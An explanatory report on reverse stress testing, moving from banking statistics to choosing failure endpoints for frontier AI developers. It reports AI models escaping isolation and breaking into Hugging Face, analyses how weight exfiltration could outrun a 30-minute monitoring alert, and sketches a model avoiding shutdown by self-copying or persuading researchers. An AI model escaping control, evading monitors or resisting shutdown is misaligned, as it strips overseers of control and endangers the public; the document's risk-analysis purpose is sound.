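The squared distance of a scenario is x′Σ⁻¹x, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and the prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row. If the causes follow a normal distribution, scenarios become less likely as this distance grows. The likeliest failure is therefore the closest scenario whose loss is at least L, and three steps lead to it:

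1. The closest failing scenario loses exactly L. If it lost more, the bank could shrink every shock slightly and still fail, which would give a closer scenario.
2. At the closest point, no small change that keeps the loss at L can shorten the distance. This is true only if Σ⁻¹x is a multiple of a. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives x = kΣa, where k is a number still to be found.
3. The loss in that scenario is k × a′Σa. Since this must equal L, k = L ÷ (a′Σa).

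The result is:

x* = LΣa ÷ (a′Σa)

distance = L ÷ √(a′Σa)

Because √(a′Σa) is the standard deviation of the loss, the distance is simply the fatal loss measured in standard deviations.

### How one correlation changes the answer

For this bank, Σa = (100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5, 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5) = (25, 4), and a′Σa = 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Multiplying (25, 4) by 6/7 gives a 21.4% fall in house prices and a 3.4-point rise in unemployment. The distance is 6 ÷ √7 = 2.27 standard deviations.

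If the two causes were uncorrelated, the most likely failure scenario would be a 24% fall in prices and a 2.4-point rise in unemployment, at a distance of 2.68. The bank loses the same 6 points in every scenario in the next table.

| House price fall | Rise in unemployment | Distance if correlation is 0.5 | Distance if correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 points | 3.46 | 3.00 |
| 24% | 2.4 points | 2.40 | 2.68 |
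| 21.4% | 3.4 points | 2.27 | 2.74 |
| 15% | 6 points | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 0% | 12 points | 6.93 | 6.00 |

Under a normal distribution, the chance of losing 6 points or more is about 1.2% with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.4% with none. The choice of correlation changes the probability threefold but the scenario much less, so the bank would prepare for a housing slump with rising unemployment in either case. An AI developer would similarly underestimate its risk if it treated its safeguards as independent when one condition could defeat several at once.

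The table also shows a weakness of changing one factor at a time. With a correlation of 0.5, a 30% price fall with no change in unemployment lies at a distance of 3.46. Adding a 3-point rise in unemployment reduces the distance to 3.00 and increases the loss to 7.5 points, so the scenario becomes more plausible and more harmful. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) gives the general rule that an analyst who fixes one factor should set the others to their expected values given that factor, because no other choice is more plausible.

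### When losses do not rise in proportion

The formula assumes that doubling a shock doubles the loss. Real losses often grow faster than the shock, and some change direction, so Breuer and colleagues search numerically. They also reverse the problem by setting a maximum distance and looking for the scenario within it that causes the largest loss.

In one example, a bank has made 100 loans of 10,000 euros each, which the borrowers must repay in Swiss francs. The bank expects a profit of about 16,000 euros. In a hand-picked scenario where GDP falls by 3%, it still earns 15,950 euros. The search found an equally extreme scenario, also at 5.42 standard deviations, in which the bank loses 98,101 euros. That loss is about 10% of the loans, more than the 8% the bank must hold as capital against them. The fall in GDP hardly affected this bank because its main danger was the exchange rate.

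| Largest distance allowed | Exchange rate in the worst scenario | Expected result (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Franc falls by 2.0 standard deviations | Profit of 15,400 |
| 4 | Franc rises by 3.8 standard deviations | Loss of 26,084 |
| 6 | Franc rises by 5.7 standard deviations | Loss of 136,000 |

A small fall in the franc hurts the bank more than a small rise, but for large moves the rise is worse. The bank earns its margin in francs, so a small fall reduces its profit. A large rise increases what the borrowers owe in euros until many of them default. An analyst who extrapolated from the effect of small changes would have prepared for a large fall instead of a large rise.

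Changes in the exchange rate, the interest rate and GDP also caused larger losses together than separately. At a distance of 4, the losses from moving them one at a time add up to only 66% of the loss from moving all three at once.

The distances are only as reliable as the data used to calculate them. If GDP followed a normal distribution, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would happen about once in 30 million years. But in Haldane's long record for Britain, deeper falls happened about once every 25 years, so this model too was probably fitted to unusually calm years.

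How an analyst defines "plausible" can change the result. Suppose two analysts examine the same bonds and each searches the region that contains 95% of the probability. If one describes interest rates with 150 factors and the other with 310, the second will find a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the distance instead of the probability. McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, offer insurers another measure of plausibility, which excludes any scenario that a straight cut can separate from nearly all of the probability. They then choose the remaining scenario that leaves the insurer with the lowest net assets.

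### Fat tails and too few large losses

Extreme changes in financial markets are far more common than a normal distribution implies, a property statisticians call fat tails. For the bank exposed to house prices, a loss of 12 points has a chance of about 1 in 350,000 under a normal distribution. Under a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 with the same standard deviations and correlation. The most likely scenario that produces this loss is the same under both distributions.

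*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) describes a method that doesn't require estimating the whole distribution. It averages the change in each market factor over the past periods in which the loss reached the threshold. With fat tails, a few very large losses make this average more extreme than the most likely scenario, so the method scales it down by multiplying it by a factor, which is between 0.80 and 0.86 for typical market data.

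They applied this to a basket of currencies measured against the US dollar, half of it in British pounds and the rest split equally among four others. For the worst 5% of months, the likeliest scenario was:

| Currency | Share of basket | Change against the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| British pound | 50% | −4.4% |
| Australian dollar | 12.5% | −5.6% |
| Euro | 12.5% | −4.1% |
| Swiss franc | 12.5% | −4.0% |
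| Japanese yen | 12.5% | +1.0% |

The yen rises in this scenario, even though that slightly reduces the loss, because the pound's largest falls in the data tended to coincide with a stronger yen. An analyst picking a bad month by hand would probably have made every currency fall.

But the worst 5% of the 143 months is only about seven months. Glasserman and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five factors. With ten large losses, the ranges that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With 50 large losses, they did so 84% to 89% of the time. The currency result is therefore a useful suggestion about the yen, but it is too imprecise for its decimal places to mean much.

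The method also needs past losses at least as large as the threshold. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) adapts it for cases where such losses are scarce, using statistical techniques designed for extremes.

In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) creates scenarios more severe than any in the data by stretching each past observation. The method multiplies the largest factor by a chosen number and smaller factors by less. With a multiple of 3, an observation of (20, 2) becomes about (60, 3). The method relies on a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, nearly all very large losses arise in one of a few ways, and that stretching preserves those ways.

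Deo tested the method on two simulated networks, one of insurers sharing losses and one of firms that owe each other money. The method reproduced the pattern of large losses even where standard methods generated no sufficiently severe scenarios. Deo warns that a model can match the behaviour of each factor and all the correlations between factors, yet still be wrong about how the factors combine in a crisis.

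However, stretching cannot introduce a new kind of cause, because a factor that was zero in every past observation stays zero at any multiple. The method can make a past storm more severe, but it cannot produce a type of attack that has never happened.

### The cost of searching, and the many answers

Grundke and Pliszka (2015), in *A macroeconomic reverse stress test*, searched for the scenarios that would use up the capital of a simplified bank. The bank borrowed short-term and lent for longer periods, and its capital was about 8% of its assets. Each scenario combined four factors: economic growth, the general level of interest rates, the gap between short-term and long-term rates, and a hidden factor for borrowers' health. Each factor could take 17 values, from four standard deviations below average to four above, which gives 83,521 (17⁴) scenarios. They simulated the bank's results 1,000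 times for each scenario.

Even this small problem reached the limit of the computer used. With ten factors, the same grid would have about 2 trillion scenarios. Better search methods can reduce the work, but a bank with thousands of assets still has to decide which factors to leave out.

The calculation found 4,253 scenarios that used up the bank's capital, to within 5%. The most likely one combined a slight economic downturn with lower short-term interest rates and higher long-term rates, which reduced the value of the bank's loans. This result depends on ignoring new business, because a bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term earns more on new loans when the gap between the two rates widens.

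Grundke and Pliszka also had little data, with only 28 yearly observations. That was too few to establish how the factors depend on one another, so they repeated the search under several assumptions about that dependence. The most likely scenario had the same general form each time, which is better evidence than any single run.

Reporting only the likeliest scenario can still mislead if others are almost as likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) describes a method that searches for geopolitical and economic shocks that would push a bank's CET1 ratio below a threshold. It proposes reporting the likeliest scenario along with every other that is nearly as likely, including those with quite different causes.

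They intend this threshold to match the 300 basis points in the ECB's 2026 test, but their formula sets it at 97% of the starting ratio. For a bank that starts at 16%, that is a fall of only 48 basis points, to 15.52%. A bank that copied the formula would find the most likely scenario that causes a minor loss.

### What remains without a joint distribution

All these methods need an estimate of how often each combination of causes occurs (a joint distribution) to find the most likely failure. No such estimate exists for an unprecedented catastrophe. For example, a frontier AI developer cannot look up the standard deviation of attackers' skill or its correlation with safeguard failure.

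Grundke and Pliszka point out that the first half of the search, finding which scenarios end in failure, needs only a model of how causes lead to losses and not this distribution. They changed the assumed distribution in the four versions of their test that used GDP, and the number of failing scenarios stayed between 4,239 and 4,274. In all the failing scenarios they plotted, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates widened, while the other causes could substitute for one another. A bank that learned this would know what to protect itself against without knowing how likely any scenario was.

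The bank exposed to house prices can do the same with a small grid of losses, measured in percentage points of its capital ratio. The bank fails if it loses 6 points or more.

| House price fall | Unemployment unchanged | Up 4 points | Up 8 points | Up 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 4 | **6** |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | **6** | **8** |
| 20% | 4 | **6** | **8** | **10** |
| 30% | **6** | **8** | **10** | **12** |

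Four of these failures lose exactly 6 points, and the other six are worse versions of them. Shocks large enough to reach a worse version are also large enough to reach the milder one, so the chance of reaching the worse version can't be higher. The bank can therefore concentrate on the four without estimating any probabilities.

Suppose it can afford to halve its sensitivity to house prices or to unemployment, but not both. Either option would prevent three of the four failures. If it halves its sensitivity to house prices, the only remaining failure scenario is a 12-point rise in unemployment with no fall in house prices. If it halves its sensitivity to unemployment, the only one left is a 30% fall in house prices with no rise in unemployment. Under the distribution from the earlier example, the first option is clearly better because it cuts the chance of failure from 1.2% to about 0.03%,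 while the second cuts it only to 0.4%. Without the distribution, somebody has to judge which remaining scenario is less plausible.

The bank can narrow the question this far only because it knows what each shock would cost. The grid also leaves out causes that nobody listed or could measure. Grundke and Pliszka give damage to a bank's reputation as an example, and conclude that banks also need qualitative reverse stress tests.

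## Choosing the failure endpoint when the harm falls on others

A reverse stress test of a bank ends when the bank fails, whether it runs out of capital, cash or the market's confidence. That endpoint also serves the public fairly well, because a bank harms other people mostly by failing, which cuts depositors off from their money and firms off from their credit. A frontier AI developer could do its worst damage without failing, for example if its model helped somebody kill thousands of people. The company could also go bankrupt without causing a disaster for anyone else.

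### What a business-failure endpoint misses

Private failure means the company can no longer carry on its business. External failure means its work leads to catastrophic harm to other people. Either can happen without the other.

| | Developer survives | Developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe for others | Attackers use a model to design a virus. Nobody can establish how much the model helped, and customers stay. | A model disables a country's payment system. Courts award damages that exceed the developer's funds. |
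| No catastrophe for others | A model reveals some customers' files, and the developer compensates them. | A rival sells a better model for less, and investors stop covering the developer's losses. |

A developer that looks only for ways its business could fail will miss the virus. It will find the price war and the attack on the payment system, but it will treat the attack mainly as a financial problem. Its management actions might be to raise money and settle lawsuits, which would begin after the damage was done.

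Suppose a developer has $60 billion. Attackers use its model to cause $20 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer responsible for a tenth of it. The developer pays $2 billion, about 3% of its funds. At the same share, the damage would have to reach $600 billion to exhaust those funds, so a search for causes of insolvency would miss every smaller disaster of this kind.

A minor version of the first combination has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test in which the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it reached an outsider, and OpenAI stayed in business.

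A test for private failure can't replace one for external harm, but it is still worth running, because a developer short of money might cut its security staff or sell its models to a buyer who would guard them less carefully.

### Three tests with an endpoint outside the firm

British financial regulators faced a similar problem with computer failures, which can leave millions of customers without access to their money while barely affecting a bank's capital. Under operational resilience rules that took effect in March 2022, firms must identify their most important services and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the longest a service can be disrupted before further disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or endanger the financial system. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

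A bank's customers might manage for a day without making payments but start to miss rent and wages after that, so the bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours. If a test shows that it would need 30 hours to restore payments, the bank fails the test, even if the outage would cost it only a few million pounds. However, each firm sets its own tolerances, so the rules do not produce a single figure for the whole industry's resilience.

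Supervisors can also define the endpoint as the failure of a market instead of a firm. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to the same sudden market shock. It then combined their answers to see whether the markets for British government and corporate bonds would keep working. In the scenario, some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, and corporate bonds became very hard to sell. No single firm could have discovered this from its own accounts. Similarly, each AI developer could have a reasonable plan that depended on the other developers.

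The closest precedent for AI comes from nuclear power. After a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, European leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the European Union. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, based its instructions to the power company EDF largely on a joint European draft (*Resolution no. 2011-DC-2013*, 2011).

Regulators had already checked the plants' safety systems when licensing the plants. The new test assumed that those systems would fail one after another, "irrespective of the probability". EDF had to suppose that a plant lost its electricity, then its main source of cooling water, then both. It had to start from the least favourable operating condition the rules allowed, and later assume that every installation on the site was in trouble at once. For each case, it calculated how long staff would have before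 the nuclear fuel was damaged.

ASN also told EDF to look for "cliff-edge" effects, where a slightly worse event has a far worse result. For example, rising water does little harm until it reaches the top of a dike, when it floods the whole site. EDF worked forwards from the loss of its defences instead of looking for what might cause that loss, so this was not strictly a reverse stress test. But the test had a clear endpoint, damage to the fuel, and EDF measured how many hours it would take to get there.

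The European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) covers the 132 reactors then operating in the EU. At four of them, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, cooling or both. Ten had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes. National regulators saw no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all the plants needed improvements, which the Commission estimated would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total. Many plants had still not made changes that countries agreed to after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

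The engineers found all this without agreeing on how likely another Fukushima was. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the peer reviewers also wanted plants to have enough time to restore safety "without relying solely on organisational measures". A plant has little margin if its safety depends on tired staff following every procedure perfectly.

Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests left out ageing equipment and design faults, so a plant with worn-out parts could still do well. The tests also covered only the plant site, so they showed how close a plant was to an accident but not how many people the accident would hurt. ASN excluded the work of fire brigades, police and health services, although 111 of the reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The Commission ordered a separate study of emergency plans.

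### The thresholds in laws and company frameworks

Two American state laws define one possible failure endpoint for AI. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The final New York text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires the risk to be foreseeable and the harm to come from a single incident.

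Older descriptions of both laws give different thresholds. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes a bill that applied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, and the California State Assembly analysed a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100. The current New York version dates from 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators chose 50 as the threshold for imposing duties, and the number has no special technical meaning.

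OpenAI has two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses figures close to the legal ones. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for the most serious risks, sets a far higher bar for "severe harm". *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers share no standard figure. It also gives the British government's threshold for a catastrophic event of any kind.

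| Threshold | People | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | OpenAI's document for legal compliance |
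| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | 2025 edition, not specific to AI |

An attack that killed 200 people and destroyed $4 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under both American laws. It would fall short of the British threshold and well short of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it was still applying that framework while preparing a new version.

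The legal definition leaves out some harm that a developer might want to test for. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the $2 billion total might not count, because the law requires a single incident. New York also excludes losses in share value, so a collapse in the developer's own share price would not count toward the $1 billion, though it would matter greatly in a test of the developer's business.

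Most developers' safety policies rely more on capability thresholds than on harm. These thresholds are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve policies. They are useful triggers but not failure endpoints, because a model can reach one without harming anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For that ability to cause harm, somebody must misuse the model or the model must act against its instructions, and the safeguards must then fail.

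### A death toll or an earlier point

A death toll is a poor endpoint for the test, even though deaths are what people want to prevent. The developer's last chance to help may come months before anyone can count the dead. The toll also depends on hospitals, the weather and other things the developer knows little about.

Nuclear regulators solved this by choosing an earlier endpoint, damage to the fuel. The equivalent for AI is the point after which the developer can no longer prevent the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer can't recall the copies. If the model gives an attacker working instructions for a weapon, the attacker still has them after the developer closes the account.

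Both state laws list earlier events, called critical safety incidents, that developers must report. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The only listed event that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a developer used the whole list for a reverse stress test, most of its endpoints would come after people had been killed or injured, so it should make the theft itself the endpoint.

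An earlier endpoint also lets the developer measure its safety margin in minutes or hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced monitoring after the incident that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If a model started copying its own weights to an outside computer, the alert took the full 30 minutes, and staff needed another hour to cut the connection, the copying could run for 90 minutes.

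| Time needed to copy the weights | Time when staff cut the connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.5 hours | Staff stop it with 1.5 hours to spare |
| 2 hours | 1.5 hours | Staff stop it with half an hour to spare |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | The copy has been complete for half an hour |

This is a cliff edge. A faster connection has turned a success into a complete failure, even though the model is no more capable in the last row than in the first.

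An early endpoint may not lead to a catastrophe. Thieves might never use the weights they stole, for example. A developer could also choose an early event mainly because its safeguards handle that event well. The developer can reduce both problems by first specifying the final harm, such as 1,000 deaths, and then working back to the last moment when it could still have prevented them. Engineers can then test an earlier event that matters because it could lead to that harm.

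### One endpoint or several

Working backward from different endpoints turns up different causes, as it did for the bank that could fail through losses or through a run. If a developer's only endpoint is "more than 50 deaths", its staff can satisfy it with whichever scenario they know best. They might describe a chemical attack in detail and never consider how a model could escape their control.

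The policies that METR compared differ in the harms they cover. In December 2025, Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If each company chose endpoints only from its own policy, Meta would never test for loss of control.

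A developer needs at least one endpoint each for mass-casualty misuse, loss of control and the collapse of critical infrastructure. It may also need two levels of severity. Staff who check suspicious accounts by hand might stop one small group before it killed 50 people, but hundreds of groups at once could overwhelm them. With more than perhaps six endpoints, though, analysts will probably have too little time to investigate any of them properly. A regulator could set a few endpoints for every developer and ask each developer to add its own, much as Lloyd's does with insurers.

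### Harm that several parties cause together

Few AI catastrophes would have a single cause. An attacker might plan with one company's model, design a weapon with another's, find the remaining information in published papers and buy equipment from a careless supplier. If every developer tests only for harm that its model causes alone, none of them will examine this attack.

The current laws require a model to "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a wider test than New York's bill once used. That bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The wider test still excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

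That exclusion is reasonable in a law, since a developer can't withdraw a textbook from libraries. But measuring only what a model adds to existing tools can hide a growing danger, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% compared with the tools already available. Each increase looks modest, but together they raise the chance by 61%. A developer that compares its model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as the year before the first release, will notice the total increase. However, a careful developer may then hold back a model while less careful rivals release theirs, which leaves the public little safer.

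The endpoint of a reverse stress test should be the harm itself, no matter who else contributed to it. Analysts can then look for anything the developer could have done to prevent it. Legal blame is a separate matter. The New York act expressly allows a developer to argue that somebody else was responsible, but an engineer who starts from that argument will stop looking for weaknesses too soon.

### When no loss figure helps

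Human extinction would meet any of the numerical thresholds, but none of them would help a developer prepare for it. An analyst who has to explain how 50 people, or even 5,000, could die will naturally choose a disaster smaller than extinction. Raising the threshold to eight billion would not help much either, because nobody would remain to receive compensation or correct the mistake, and no amount of capital could absorb the loss.

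Such an outcome differs from others because it is permanent, so the endpoint should be the loss of the ability to recover. OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer could make this specific enough to test by defining failure as the point at which an AI system is running on computers that nobody responsible can switch off, and it can obtain more computers faster than people can shut them down. Staff can investigate how a system could reach that point without calculating how many people it would then kill.

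Not every escape would end in extinction, so the developer still has to judge how much to spend on preventing one.

### Would developers test for other people's losses?

One objection is that companies have little reason to look for harm that others would bear. A manager who finds that a product could kill thousands of people may have to delay it, and a written record of the finding could later help the victims' lawyers. Regulators can fine a developer that breaks the disclosure rules, but only up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. The rules for large developers apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

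The courts provide a stronger incentive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper also notes that nuclear operators are liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. By the reasoning in the tugboat case, a developer that skipped a cheap and obvious test could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals had skipped it too.

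Liability is limited, however, because a company can't pay more than it has, and US law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. As Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap doesn't limit the harm. The threat of damages therefore gives a developer too little reason to prepare for the worst catastrophes.

It is better for someone outside the company to choose the endpoint. Before Fukushima, according to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. In the European tests, operators did the analysis, but regulators chose the failures, national authorities reviewed the results, and experts from other countries visited 23 sites. Operators could still overestimate how long their batteries would last, but they couldn't exclude a loss of power as too unlikely.

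Another objection is that developers can't predict how an epidemic would spread or which hospitals would lose power. This is a good reason not to let a developer estimate the death toll alone, but a weak reason to avoid external endpoints. EDF could calculate how long the fuel would stay cool without predicting cancer cases. Similarly, a developer can work out how its safeguards might fail, while public health agencies and infrastructure operators estimate what would happen next. Unless someone arranges for those estimates, the test will leave out harm to others, as the nuclear tests left out harm beyond the plant boundary.

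Developers can also be wrong about their own models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. A test that starts by assuming the model has escaped is useful because the developer can run it without first believing that escape is possible.

### A checklist for a usable endpoint

- It describes harm to people outside the company, and the harm counts whether or not the company survives.
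- An outsider could tell whether a scenario had reached it. "Serious misuse of our models" is too vague, while "more than 1,000 deaths from one attack" is clear.
- It includes the last moment at which the developer could have prevented the harm, and staff can measure how much time they would have before then.
- It applies even if other companies, criminals or public information contributed.
- It specifies whether many small incidents add up, and over what period.
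- Permanent outcomes have an endpoint of their own, based on losing the ability to recover instead of on a number of deaths.
- Someone who does not profit from the model has set or approved it.
- If it borrows a figure from a law or a company framework, it gives the version and date. An analyst using an old summary of the RAISE Act would still be testing for 100 casualties.

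## Scenario and reverse stress tests proposed for AI developers

A developer that has chosen a failure endpoint still needs a method for finding the scenarios that lead to it. Researchers have proposed several, and the European Union's code of practice for AI now calls for developers to write scenarios. Neither the code nor the state laws in California and New York require a reverse stress test. A Meta policy comes closest in practice, since it starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to their causes.

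### Methods borrowed from other industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks. Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 methods and selected ten, leaving out those that cover only business risks or neglect rare, extreme events.

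One of the ten techniques is scenario analysis. A developer picks a few driving forces, such as how many companies compete and whether they release their models openly, and combines them into several possible futures. Staff then discuss what could go wrong in each. Koessler and Schuett also suggest starting with an emergency, which is closer to a stress test. Their examples are a leaked model, a test showing that a model understands its own situation unusually well, and a model that escapes onto the internet. Staff would work out what harm could follow and plan a response. The escape is easier to imagine now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

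The fishbone method works in the other direction. Analysts draw an unwanted event as the head of a fish and broad categories of causes as its bones. For each category, they keep asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Suppose the event is a model avoiding shutdown during a safety test. The analysts might use three categories:

- The model's abilities. It might be able to copy itself to another computer.
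- The researchers. The model might persuade one of them not to switch it off.
- The testing process. There might be a gap between shifts when nobody is watching.

This is close to the first half of a reverse stress test, but it produces only a diagram of causes. Someone still has to join the causes into a sequence that ends in catastrophe, judge whether the sequence is plausible and decide what to change. Koessler and Schuett warn that the method misses causes in any category that nobody listed. It also handles feedback loops badly, such as developers cutting their safety testing because their rivals have cut theirs.

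None of the ten methods is called a reverse stress test, although British regulators had required banks to run such tests for more than a decade. Koessler and Schuett note that "stress testing" in AI can also describe attempts to make a model produce harmful output, which developers usually call red-teaming. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard holds, but not how much damage its failure would cause.

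Koessler and Schuett "strongly" recommend risk matrices and recommend scenario analysis and the fishbone method less strongly. They use a matrix only to compare risks that other methods have already identified, so their stronger recommendation doesn't mean they think matrices find more dangers. Their matrix can also pair harm with vulnerability instead of likelihood. This suits an unprecedented attack better, since engineers can investigate how easily someone could steal a model even if nobody knows how often thieves will try.

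They did not test any of the methods at an AI company. They caution that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, so developers should not treat them as predictions.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure, which they call dark speculation and base partly on the US Treasury's fictional attack on Atlanta. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses sees only the observed ones. The procedure is meant to move events out of the unimagined group before they happen:

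1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines all these figures into one estimate of the total risk.
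5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle repeats.

Each story must specify who acts, in what order and in what circumstances. The actors can be people, AI systems or nature. A story is most useful if it has a turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the catastrophe. In one example, an attacker designs a nerve agent with an AI model's help and spreads it on New York subway trains, exposing 5,000 passengers. The attacker's request to the model is a turning point. If somebody noticed it, the authorities could check laboratories and warn the transit system.

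The writers and underwriters work separately because people who have spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to find it too believable. An underwriter who had no part in writing the scenario can conclude that it is close to impossible, which would stop the agency from overreacting to every frightening idea.

### What the model proves

Carpenter and colleagues also present a mathematical model. Its main result gives the loss that an analyst overlooks by not using the procedure. For each imagined risk:

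overlooked yearly loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the expected number of events per year, ξ is the average loss per event, and π is the share of the risk the analyst would have noticed anyway. For several risks, the total overlooked loss is the sum of the overlooked losses from each.

Suppose the underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack on payment systems once in 100 years, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. If an analyst who works without the procedure notices a fifth of this risk, she counts $100 million and overlooks $400 million. She also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year, because she gives too little weight to rare, enormous losses.

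The result is less impressive than it looks, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. It also assumes that she can't estimate the imagined risks better than they can. The next table shows what happens if the underwriters are wrong about how often the attack would occur.

| True yearly chance of the attack | True expected loss ($ million) | Underwriters' estimate ($ million) | Estimate without the procedure ($ million) |
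|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 1% | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 500 | 100 |

In the last row, the analyst who did not speculate is much closer to the truth, yet under the formula she still overlooked $400 million. In this model, then, a longer list of risks leads to a higher estimate, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

In one version of Carpenter and colleagues' model, the underwriters misjudge the size of losses, but their errors average out to zero, so the estimate becomes less precise without being pushed up or down. But underwriters who all read the same alarming story might well err in the same direction. In another version, the writers exaggerate a disaster and the underwriters correct for it. The correction works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the story becomes more extreme, which the model assumes. The Treasury's terrorism exercise provides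 no evidence on this point because it left out probabilities.

The detail of the stories creates another difficulty. An attack on a particular street corner on a particular morning is extremely unlikely, even if such attacks are common. If 1,000 different attacks of the same kind each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 0.1%, a thousand times the chance of any single attack. The agency therefore has to tell the underwriters whether to estimate the chance of the exact story or of any similar event.

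Under the model, the agency should keep writing stories as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. The benefit is largest in the early rounds and when other analysts would be slow to notice the same dangers on their own.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The model treats catastrophes as independent. In reality, attackers may strike repeatedly once they discover a weakness, and a failed power grid can bring down other services.
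- Writers tend to invent events that resemble ones they already know, or that are especially dramatic.
- Published stories could give attackers ideas. An AI system that wanted to evade its overseers could also read the stories and choose something they had not imagined.

They suggest keeping some stories private, but this conflicts with the fifth step of their own procedure and would make it harder for developers to learn from one another.

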